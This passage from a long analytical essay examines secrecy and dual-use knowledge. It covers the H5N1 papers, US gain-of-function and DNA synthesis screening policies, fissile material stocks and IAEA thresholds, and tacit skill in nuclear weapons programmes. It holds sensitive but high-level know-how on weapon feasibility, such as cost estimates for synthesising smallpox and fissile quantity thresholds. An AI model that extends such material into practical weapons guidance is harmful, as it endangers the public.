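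The policies that followed were narrower than the idea. By 2016 they applied only to federally funded projects that used an agent from a set list and involved one of seven types of experiment. The poliovirus synthesis, which had helped prompt the effort, would not have been covered. Neither would research on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, unless it used a listed agent. According to Evans, the Fink committee had meant its seven types only as suggestions.

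### The H5N1 papers

The advisory board faced its hardest case in 2011, over H5N1, a bird influenza that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but very rarely passed between people. Two teams had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in influenza research. NIH had helped fund both teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The researchers wanted to know whether bird flu could start a human pandemic and which viral changes health agencies should watch for.

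Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals print the main findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Classification was hardly realistic by then, since both teams had worked in the open, one of them abroad, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The journals would consider cuts if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. American policy had no category between open and classified, and officials failed to create one in time.

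In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by influenza specialists, favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and supported Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

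Evans argues that more communication, rather than less, solved the problem. In his account, the board's concerns eased once the authors had added information about the research's purpose, its public health value and the precautions they had taken. He also quotes Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of intelligence and bioterrorism, who criticised intelligence agencies for relying on the manuscripts to judge the papers a security risk. She thought that one properly trained analyst could have learned far more from ten days of laboratory visits.

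There is some truth to this. Early reports had led many people to assume that Fouchier's ferrets died when they caught the virus through the air, and one of the clarifications was that they had not. But a third of the board still voted against his paper after reading the revised version. By the time the board reconsidered, it was also clear that the limited distribution it had recommended was not available. For both reasons, its change of mind is weak evidence that context makes a paper safe.

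Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. European export rules cover listed pathogens and technical information about them, and Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export. Erasmus replied that the rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012.

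Erasmus went to court anyway to establish that it had not needed a licence. A Dutch district court sided with the government in September 2013. It read the exemptions narrowly, partly because the experiments had a practical aim. In 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without settling whether such a paper needs a licence.

The Dutch case is probably the closest biology has come to the *Progressive* case. In both, a government claimed the power to block publication of a text it had not written, and the higher court never ruled on the substance. The Dutch government, however, approved publication, and it did not do so for lack of a law to stop it. Influenza researchers, health agencies and countries with infected poultry all wanted the results, whereas very few people outside weapons laboratories had any practical use for the design of a hydrogen bomb.

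### Two reconstructed viruses

Two other publication decisions ended the same way. In 2005 American scientists finished sequencing the genome of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic and used it to rebuild the virus. Shortly before publication, federal officials asked the newly formed advisory board to look at the papers. The board supported publication, and *Science* and *Nature* published them. Elisa Harris notes that the same information can help health agencies watch for dangerous strains and help someone bring back an extinct one.

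The second case involved horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A Canadian team rebuilt the virus from DNA ordered from a company, with money from an American drug firm that wanted a better vaccine. Critics said the work brought the synthesis of smallpox closer. Two prominent journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* accepted it after its committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and published it in January 2018. One journal's rejection has little effect when an author can submit to another. The reviewers who held back fission papers in 1940 had far fewer journals to deal with.

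### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

After the H5N1 dispute, the American government shifted its focus from papers to experiments. It wrote oversight policies in 2012 and 2014, paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research in 2014, replaced the pause with a review system in 2017 and revised the rules in 2024. In this debate, gain-of-function research means altering an infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts.

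In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a stricter policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the agency's May and June 2025 notices implementing the order. Forty projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) on why the new rules are controversial.

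The stricter policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bars federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening the protection from vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. A new independent body must first review any project that might produce one of these outcomes. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

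A project like the 1918 reconstruction could now have great difficulty getting federal money. The policy would not have covered the horsepox project, because a private company paid for it and Canadians carried it out. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations would require further action by Congress. For now, universities with federal life-science funding must report relevant private projects once a year, and institutions without it are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

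The policy governs funding, but parts of it affect publication. A project's plan for reducing risk can include warning journals before submission and managing how information is shared, and authors may have to describe any such conditions in their cover letters. Under the policy, journals "should consider" doing their own reviews. These provisions are hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, which forbids restrictions on reporting unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows them. The federal health department's preparedness office, ASPR, states in its summary of the policy that the government does not intend to impede publishing. How far agencies will go in restricting publication depends on their guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a page of updates for its researchers, still listed the policy under future changes and said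 that NIH was keeping the suspended projects on hold until NIH's own requirements were ready.

Purely computational research is mostly exempt from the ban, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent, or if the computational work involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose to set up a group to monitor AI developments instead of banning funding. The strictest American policy so far on pathogen research therefore mostly exempts the design stage, where AI design tools are most useful.

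### Are lists the problem?

The new policy describes itself as a move from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb 2026) also presents this as the main break with the past. The change is close to what Evans asked for ten years earlier. In his view, lists of agents and experiments come from treating knowledge as separate facts, but the danger of a finding depends on who has it, their training and equipment, and what they want to do. He wanted officials to spend less effort on restricting access to facts and more on long-term contact with laboratories, and he cited an FBI outreach programme for scientists as a promising example.

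He was right about the gaps, since no list can include an organism nobody has made yet. He adds that by the time scientists know a new organism is dangerous, they have usually published a long description of it.

But the great advantage of a list is that a researcher can check it and know whether the rule applies. The 2026 policy has no such list, and its vague wording drew early criticism. Even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that it would complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of such research, told reporters that the policy could turn out both too loose and too strict, Huxiu reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expected it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society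 for Microbiology said the categories were so broad that shutting down the work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The policy still uses a list, but it replaced the list of organisms with one of seven outcomes and asks scientists to predict which outcomes are likely. A long list can be just as vague as a general standard. In 1999 the Department of Energy had a list of sensitive subjects for conversations with foreigners. Its examples under biological weapons included genome databases, genetic engineering techniques and vaccines, which together cover much of modern biology.

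Evans's more basic claim, that knowledge does not come in pieces, seems to fit laboratory methods, which depend heavily on skill, better than it fits measurements. The American result on graphite in 1940 was a single fact, and withholding it may have mattered. A genome sequence is also discrete, a string of letters that anyone can copy perfectly, although using it in a laboratory takes much more than the string.

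### Restricting data instead of papers

AI makes this distinction more important because biological AI models learn from data files. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) argue that what a model can do is closely tied to the kind of data it was trained on. They propose sorting pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" by how much the data are expected to add to dangerous capabilities, and governing new data in the sensitive levels. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the argument in *Science*.

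Jaspreet Pannu, who co-wrote that article, explained the aim in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She said legitimate researchers should have access to risky data, but nobody should post the data where people can download them anonymously. Some leading AI developers already leave viral data out of training voluntarily, but they have to guess which data matter because no expert guidance exists.

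This would create the middle category that officials lacked in 2012. Biologists have long accepted exceptions to openness when they could see the reason for them. NIH already limits access to genetic data from human volunteers and sets security standards for the people who use them. Those rules exist to protect privacy, but they work in a similar way, because researchers must apply and someone checks who they are. The National Academies acknowledged in 2004 that biologists routinely accept secrecy in work for companies, including review of their manuscripts before publication.

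Other proposals would put the controls elsewhere. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), would set levels of access to the AI tools and check who the users are. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, wants one tiered framework for the biological data that federal agencies hold, partly to make those data easier to combine. Making them easier to combine could undermine the controls, since a well-organised collection is more useful to everyone who gains access.

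A limited restriction of this kind is easier to justify than controls on papers, because it would apply before hundreds of people had seen a result and would affect only a small part of biology. The microbiology society gave about one in 45 manuscripts special review in 2002, which suggests that a narrow screen need not burden most scientists. The Fink committee objected that mandatory controls would be expensive and achieve little, but it was considering much broader controls.

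Two difficulties remain. The first is that data already public will stay public, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it further on those data, even if the developer left them out. The Tolman committee faced a similar problem in 1945, when it had to decide what was worth protecting after so much had become known, but one government still largely controlled that field. The second is that when a new virus starts to spread, laboratories everywhere need its sequence within days to make tests and vaccines, and the data may look most sensitive at that very moment. A tiered system would need an exception for outbreaks that takes effect without waiting for a committee to meet.

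## Material and cost accounts: fissile material against laboratory supplies

How much a secret protects depends on what else a weapon-maker needs. For the first atomic bombs, the accounts show where the money went. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending by site up to the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time:

| Site or item | Million dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
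| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 62.9% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials (mostly uranium) | 103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos (weapons design) | 74 | 3.9% |
| Research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1.4% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford took 83.5 per cent of the Manhattan Project's total spending, about 21 dollars for every dollar spent at Los Alamos. Staffing was just as lopsided. Los Alamos is barely visible on a chart of the project's workforce on Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data (2013), with a couple of thousand people at most.

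Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, notes that nearly three quarters of the project's money went on plant and the rest on operations. He concludes that the project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research. Oppenheimer similarly told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

Wartime haste inflated production's share of the cost. The Army built three kinds of enrichment plant as well as plutonium reactors because nobody knew which would work in time. But production would still have been most of the cost with a single route to the material. Hanford alone cost more than five times as much as Los Alamos, which would put production at 84 per cent of their combined cost. Gas centrifuges later made enrichment much cheaper, so the 1945 shares would not hold for every later project.

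The figures support the claim that someone who had only the weapon design would still have had most of the work ahead, but they do not show that knowledge was unimportant. Wellerstein points out that the hardest parts of the work included the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants, which official histories silently left out. Some of the money spent at Oak Ridge therefore paid for learning how to build the plants there.

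That was a barrier for some actors and not for others. Brookings' figures put the project at about 0.6 per cent of US spending on the war, which a large industrial state could afford and a sect or terrorist group could not. Germany is harder to classify. Wellerstein thinks its scientists were not too far behind in their understanding but never came close to an industrial programme, and that this mattered much more than any error in their physics. If he is right, American physicists' decision to withhold the graphite measurement in 1940 probably made less difference than Quist suggests, since a German reactor would still have needed an industrial complex like Hanford around it.

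### Counting and guarding fissile material

Plants of that size are hard to hide, and inspectors can weigh and track what they produce. Plutonium is easier to detect by its radiation than highly enriched uranium, which emits much less.

The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection sort fissile material by how useful it would be to a thief. Category I, the strictest level, starts at two kilograms of plutonium or five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Category II covers smaller amounts, down to 500 grams of plutonium or one kilogram of uranium-235, and Category III goes down to 15 grams of either. The category determines how many layers of fences, guards and access checks a site should have. Pathogen rules have no real equivalent of these thresholds, because a trace of a living organism can be grown into any quantity.

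World stocks are enormous by comparison. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates them each year. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives these figures for the beginning of 2025, in tonnes:

| | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 1,240 | 570 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
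| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | about 8 | about 165 |

Less than a tenth of the world's weapon-usable material is under any international check. That share includes about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but probably does not inspect at present. IAEA safeguards cover all the material in countries without nuclear weapons, as the NPT requires, including 44.4 tonnes of Japanese plutonium. Nuclear-armed states hold nearly all the rest, and its protection against theft depends mostly on their own guards and bookkeeping. A hundred-thousandth of the total stock would be 18 kilograms, several times the Category I threshold.

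Outsiders are also getting less information about some stocks. China has not declared its civilian plutonium since its report for 2016, and the United States skipped its report for 2023, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finds that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. SIPRI lost one source of official data in February 2026, when the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired without a replacement.

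Plans to dispose of surplus material have also stalled. Russia formally left a plutonium disposal agreement with the United States in October 2025. In May that year, the American government had ended its own programme for diluting and disposing of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. As a result, more companies may hold plutonium, which has been controllable partly because so few places had any.

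### What the theft record can show

The IAEA's database lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control (*IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, Physics Today, 2026). The total is alarming mainly because it combines very different kinds of incident. Only 14 per cent involved nuclear material of any kind, and 359 of the total, nearly 8 per cent, were connected with trafficking or malicious use. Most seizures of weapon-usable material have involved grams, and the few known seizures of kilograms date from the mid-1990s.

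Radioactive material in general is most vulnerable in transit. Nuclear Engineering International reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts over the same period, almost 55 per cent of them in transit. The material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of the transit cases. Industry and medicine ship radioactive sources constantly. Most of what thieves take would be useless in a nuclear explosive.

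The database has gaps, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded. States report voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participating states did so in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Some states also report old incidents late, so a rise in the annual count may not mean a rise in thefts.

Radiation monitors also contribute less to detection than one might expect. In five consecutive cases listed in Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, the last from July 2001, police investigations led to three of the discoveries and a contamination test led to one. Border detectors may have contributed to the fifth, which was the largest, at 0.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 30 per cent.

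Three decades without a known kilogram-sized seizure is fairly good evidence that fissile material is hard to steal in bulk. It is weaker evidence that nobody has stolen that much, since a theft that neither the owner nor the police noticed would not have led to a seizure.

### Organisms, equipment and prices

Nobody could inventory the world's stocks of anthrax or plague, because a laboratory can grow more within days. The equipment is also hard to track, because breweries, vaccine plants, hospitals and universities buy the same fermenters, incubators and centrifuges that a weapons programme would use. Exporting countries coordinate controls on listed pathogens and some equipment through an informal body called the Australia Group, but they cannot treat every purchase of a fermenter as suspicious.

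Synthetic DNA has become cheap. Around 2000, companies charged roughly ten dollars per letter for a made-to-order gene, and by the late 2010s the cheapest charged about ten cents. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, one expert said after the Canadian team rebuilt horsepox that a small team could synthesise smallpox for as little as $100,000.

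The $100,000 estimate is not comparable to the $1.6 billion spent at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It covers only making the virus, and it assumes a trained team repeating a kind of work that others have already done. The Manhattan Project was doing its work for the first time, at speed and by four routes at once, and it produced working weapons. The Soviet biological programme is a closer match, with about half as many staff at its peak. States that wanted a reliable military weapon found the work beyond the organism expensive, though the organism itself may be cheap.

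### Synthesis screening in 2026

If the organisms are easy to find and the equipment is ordinary, a DNA order is one of the few points where a seller can question the buyer. The provider's software compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order, and can refuse to fill it.

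American policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening has changed often. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, which companies turned into industry standards, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. In April 2024 the White House required federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen, under terms set out in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the replacement came 15 months late.

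NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

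The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violations can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, said the US policy's move from voluntary to verified screening of synthetic DNA was real progress, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also welcomed it, though he found some of the wording vague. However, NIST has to do a lot of work quickly and may not get the money, because the policy makes its duties subject to available funding. The rules also don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals.

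That exemption lets some companies skip screening to save its modest cost, which puts the firms that do screen at a disadvantage (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Many of those firms therefore want a law that binds everyone. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an *Open Letter* (GEN, 2026). As of December 2026, the United States still has no general screening law. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in the next session.

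Coverage elsewhere is uneven. In 2017 the industry's own consortium estimated that its members had about 80 per cent of the global commercial market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for 2030 of more than 80 per cent of companies screening both orders and customers. The first figure is a share of the market and the second is a share of companies, and a few large firms can hold most of the market while many small ones screen nothing.

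*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit mandate to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful and expects that foreign firms may adopt American standards without a treaty, to keep access to American customers. That could work for firms that export, but it gives a firm with only local customers no reason to change.

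Even with full coverage, screening would differ from IAEA safeguards in two ways. First, it checks only the transaction, and nobody keeps an account of what a laboratory later grows from the DNA. Second, people can obtain or make pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told reporters that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. For a pathogen that circulates in animals or is stored in many freezers, synthesis is one of several sources. Synthesis comes closest to being a chokepoint for viruses with almost no other source, such as smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

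### Where the bottleneck lies

These accounts suggest that publishing weapons knowledge raises an attacker's chance of success more when the materials are easy to get. As a simplification, that chance is the probability of getting the material multiplied by the probability of getting the knowledge. In an invented example, a group has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting fissile material and a 50 per cent chance of working out a usable design. If someone publishes the design, the group's chance of success rises from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. A group that wants a pathogen has a 90 per cent chance of getting the supplies and a 50 per cent chance of knowing what to make, so publication raises its chance of success from 45 to 90 per cent.

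The leak doubles the risk in both cases, but it adds only 0.05 percentage points when materials are scarce and 45 points when they are easy to get. Secrecy therefore matters less for nuclear weapons, which need scarce uranium, than for biological weapons, which need only cheap supplies. This also implies that nuclear secrecy was never as successful as it looked, because the scarcity of uranium prevented much of the weapon-building that secrecy seemed to prevent.

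The arithmetic assumes that material and knowledge are independent, which is reasonable for information about weapon design but not for information about enrichment, since that would help someone get the material. It also does not fit a state that already has enrichment plants, because such a state, like the second group, has largely secured its supplies. Terrorists who managed to steal enough uranium would be in the same position, so the case for relaxing about published designs depends on how well the uranium is guarded. Even doubling a very small risk may be unacceptable if the result is a destroyed city.

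Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that biological information is overtaking biological material as the main security concern. In their comparison, only large, state-like actors could build nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge, while one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Where biology falls between these depends on the attacker's money, time, equipment and skill.

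The number and skill of the likely attackers matter too. Publishing an easily discovered finding does little harm if they are a few sophisticated states, which probably know it already, but it can give many unskilled attackers a step they would never have managed alone. Lewis and colleagues also observe that information can replace other resources, so the most dangerous finding may be one that removes the need for something scarce.

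In biology, DNA synthesis has made it possible to use information in place of a physical sample, but uranium can't be produced from information. Anyone who wanted a virus used to need a sample, even if its genome had been published. Once companies could make long stretches of DNA to order, the published genome became a way to obtain the virus.

Esvelt builds on this in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Some research programmes collect animal viruses and test which could infect people and spread. He argues that once scientists publicly identify a virus as likely to cause a pandemic and post its genome, thousands of people with the right training could make it. He thinks they lack only the identification, since the supplies and methods are already available. He would therefore discourage that research and also use DNA screening, earlier outbreak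 detection and better protective equipment.

His critics reply, with good reason, that the same mutations can arise in nature whether or not anyone publishes them. Lewis and colleagues, including Gronvall, suggest thinking of nature as one of the bad actors. Withholding the H5N1 mutations would have hindered people who might misuse them, but also the health agencies watching for them in wild birds.

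Other virologists doubt that anyone can make the prediction. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* in 2018 that surveys of animal viruses would not reveal which one will cause the next pandemic, and that the money should be spent on watching for infections in people. If they are right, such surveys give little help to either attackers or vaccine developers, which weakens the case for funding them. Esvelt's case is strongest where laboratory tests can distinguish a dangerous virus from a harmless one. That is a small part of virology, so restricting it would be much less of a burden than a general system of secrecy.

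Withholding a sequence can also go wrong. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise, and they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. Without the sequence, defenders as well as attackers needed the physical sample. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, they found an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues think secrecy delayed this reassuring finding. They would weigh the modified mousepox virus differently, because the worst outcome was a vaccine-resistant smallpox epidemic and the finding was a much larger part of what an attacker would need.

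Both sides of this dispute assume that someone with the sequence and the supplies could produce a working virus. Cost accounts cannot test that assumption because they record only what materials and equipment, such as DNA and fermenters, cost. The $100,000 estimate for smallpox assumes a team that already knows how to do the work.

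## Interviews and programme histories: skills held by expert communities

Between 1989 and 1991, the University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked American nuclear weapons designers how they could tell whether a design would work. They wanted to know whether someone with fissile material and a complete set of documents could build a bomb, or would also need skills that nobody had written down. Their study came out in 1995 and again in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

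MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty people, including weapons designers and computing specialists. Most were current or retired staff of Los Alamos or of Livermore, which became the second American weapons laboratory in 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi had no security clearance, so they asked how designers worked and avoided asking about the features of particular weapons. They began with people already well known outside the laboratories and followed up contacts from there, which tilted the sample towards senior staff.

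### What the designers said about judgement

By the late 1980s designers relied on "codes", computer programs of up to a million lines that simulate a nuclear explosion. The designers denied that the codes made their knowledge fully explicit. One said that the codes accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes for only half. Designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released in a test came within 25 per cent of it.

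The designers made up the difference with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a computer code to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One designer had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside experienced colleagues. Even a recruit with the right background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

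Production needed judgement too. Factories reported nicks and scratches on weapon parts to the laboratories, and a designer decided whether each one mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for every type of weapon.

The interviewees had an interest in stressing the importance of judgement. Their laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, arguing that designers could not keep their judgement without tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, but reply that the role of judgement was not denied even by the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban, or by the computing specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that the computer codes were enough. This largely answers the charge of lobbying, although everyone they spoke to belonged to a profession whose members would benefit from seeming hard to replace.

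A bigger limitation is that these designers had spent their careers on compact warheads that left little room for error. One said that the physics of simpler, larger weapons was "quite forgiving". The interviews are therefore good evidence about maintaining a modern arsenal but much weaker evidence about building a crude first bomb. Specialists disagree about how hard a crude bomb would be to build, and at least one has shifted his position. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned in the 1970s that people who got hold of fissile material could build a bomb with ordinary equipment. He later put his name to an analysis that stressed how many kinds of experienced specialist they would need.

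### How later programmes had to relearn

The physicists of 1942 also expected the design work to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos because he thought making a bomb would be simple once the plutonium arrived. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much came from engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen. The laboratory received a small share of the Manhattan Project's money, but its staff learned a great deal.

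Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet team a detailed description of the American bomb, which they tried to copy. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, recalled that his people still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 staff for the first Soviet design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. Building the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

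Britain had experienced people as well as documents, since about twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". The programme still took five years and ended with a different design. In 1944, planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

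These histories do not show how much of the time was spent acquiring skill. Each country was also building plants to make fissile material, and its designers may simply have been waiting for the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this and decline to estimate how long design alone would take.

The Livermore case avoids the problem because the laboratory could draw on the existing American stock of material. Its staff could also read what Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, the first so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. It had no successful test until March 1955. Dennis, in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, calls this an excellent example of how hard it is to build nuclear weapons, even for competent people with full access to the classified record. The example is weaker than that suggests,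 because Livermore had deliberately tried a new design instead of copying one that worked.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1995, every foreign programme that had tested a weapon succeeded the first time. North Korea's first test, in 2006, broke the pattern by producing a much smaller explosion than planned. If the skill could pass only from person to person, some of the earlier tests should have failed too, since the Soviet, French and Chinese designers had little or no contact with people who had built a bomb before. They apparently recreated the skills they lacked, which took extra time and staff. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will bring more early failures, higher costs and delay. In 1997, the American government's reviewers said something very similar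 about classification.

Practical skill seems to have mattered less in the step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb. Three of the four countries that followed the United States took that step faster than it had, and the interviewees were more confident that written physics covered the extra part of the weapon. This fits the reviewers' view that classification most hinders states developing more advanced weapons, since missing documents matter more when practical skill is less of an obstacle.

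### Whether a weapon can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear knowledge can be lost, contrary to the common claim that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons because the knowledge will always exist. If part of the knowledge exists only in people, it can die with them. They argued that after perhaps two generations without design or production, a country that still had all its drawings would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent.

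Mackenzie and Spinardi qualified the claim heavily in their journal article. Anyone starting again would know that a bomb was possible, which the pioneers did not. They could recruit people with related skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives work, and they might settle for a crude weapon. Mackenzie and Spinardi were bolder in a newspaper article from the same summer, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, where they called the usual belief "largely wrong". Even there they allowed that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

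*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes an arsenal as a system that governments have to keep supplying with recruits, money and political support, and that starts to deteriorate when they stop. Ritchie accepts that a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. "Uninvented" therefore means slow and expensive to rebuild. That could still help other countries a lot, because a long rebuilding effort gives them time to notice it.

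Skill can also fade while a laboratory stays open. The United States stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and interviewees remembered that younger colleagues came to trust the codes completely. When testing resumed, one test showed that designers had severely underestimated how much ageing affected certain warheads, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

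The best-known loss of this kind is that of Fogbank, the codename for a classified material the United States needed to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Factories made it in the 1980s, but the government ended production and dismantled the plant in the early 1990s. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that officials decided in 2000 to resume production. According to Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, Congress's auditors found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs warhead production, "had kept few records of the process" and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

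The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material failed its final tests. The agency made Fogbank a top priority that September and failed again. It found a workable method a year later, after spending another $69 million, and delivered the first refurbished warhead seven months after that.

People drew different lessons from the affair, often to suit a policy. The NNSA denied having lost the recipe. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it blamed the ordinary difficulty of building a new plant, made worse by retirements. The Center, which campaigns for arms reductions, argued elsewhere that the auditors had found terrible mismanagement but no general lack of expertise, since the agency had foreseen the risk and then handled it badly. Others had used the loss to argue that the United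 States should design new warheads instead of repairing old ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico replied in *Curating the Stockpile* that the government had only needed to give Fogbank some priority.

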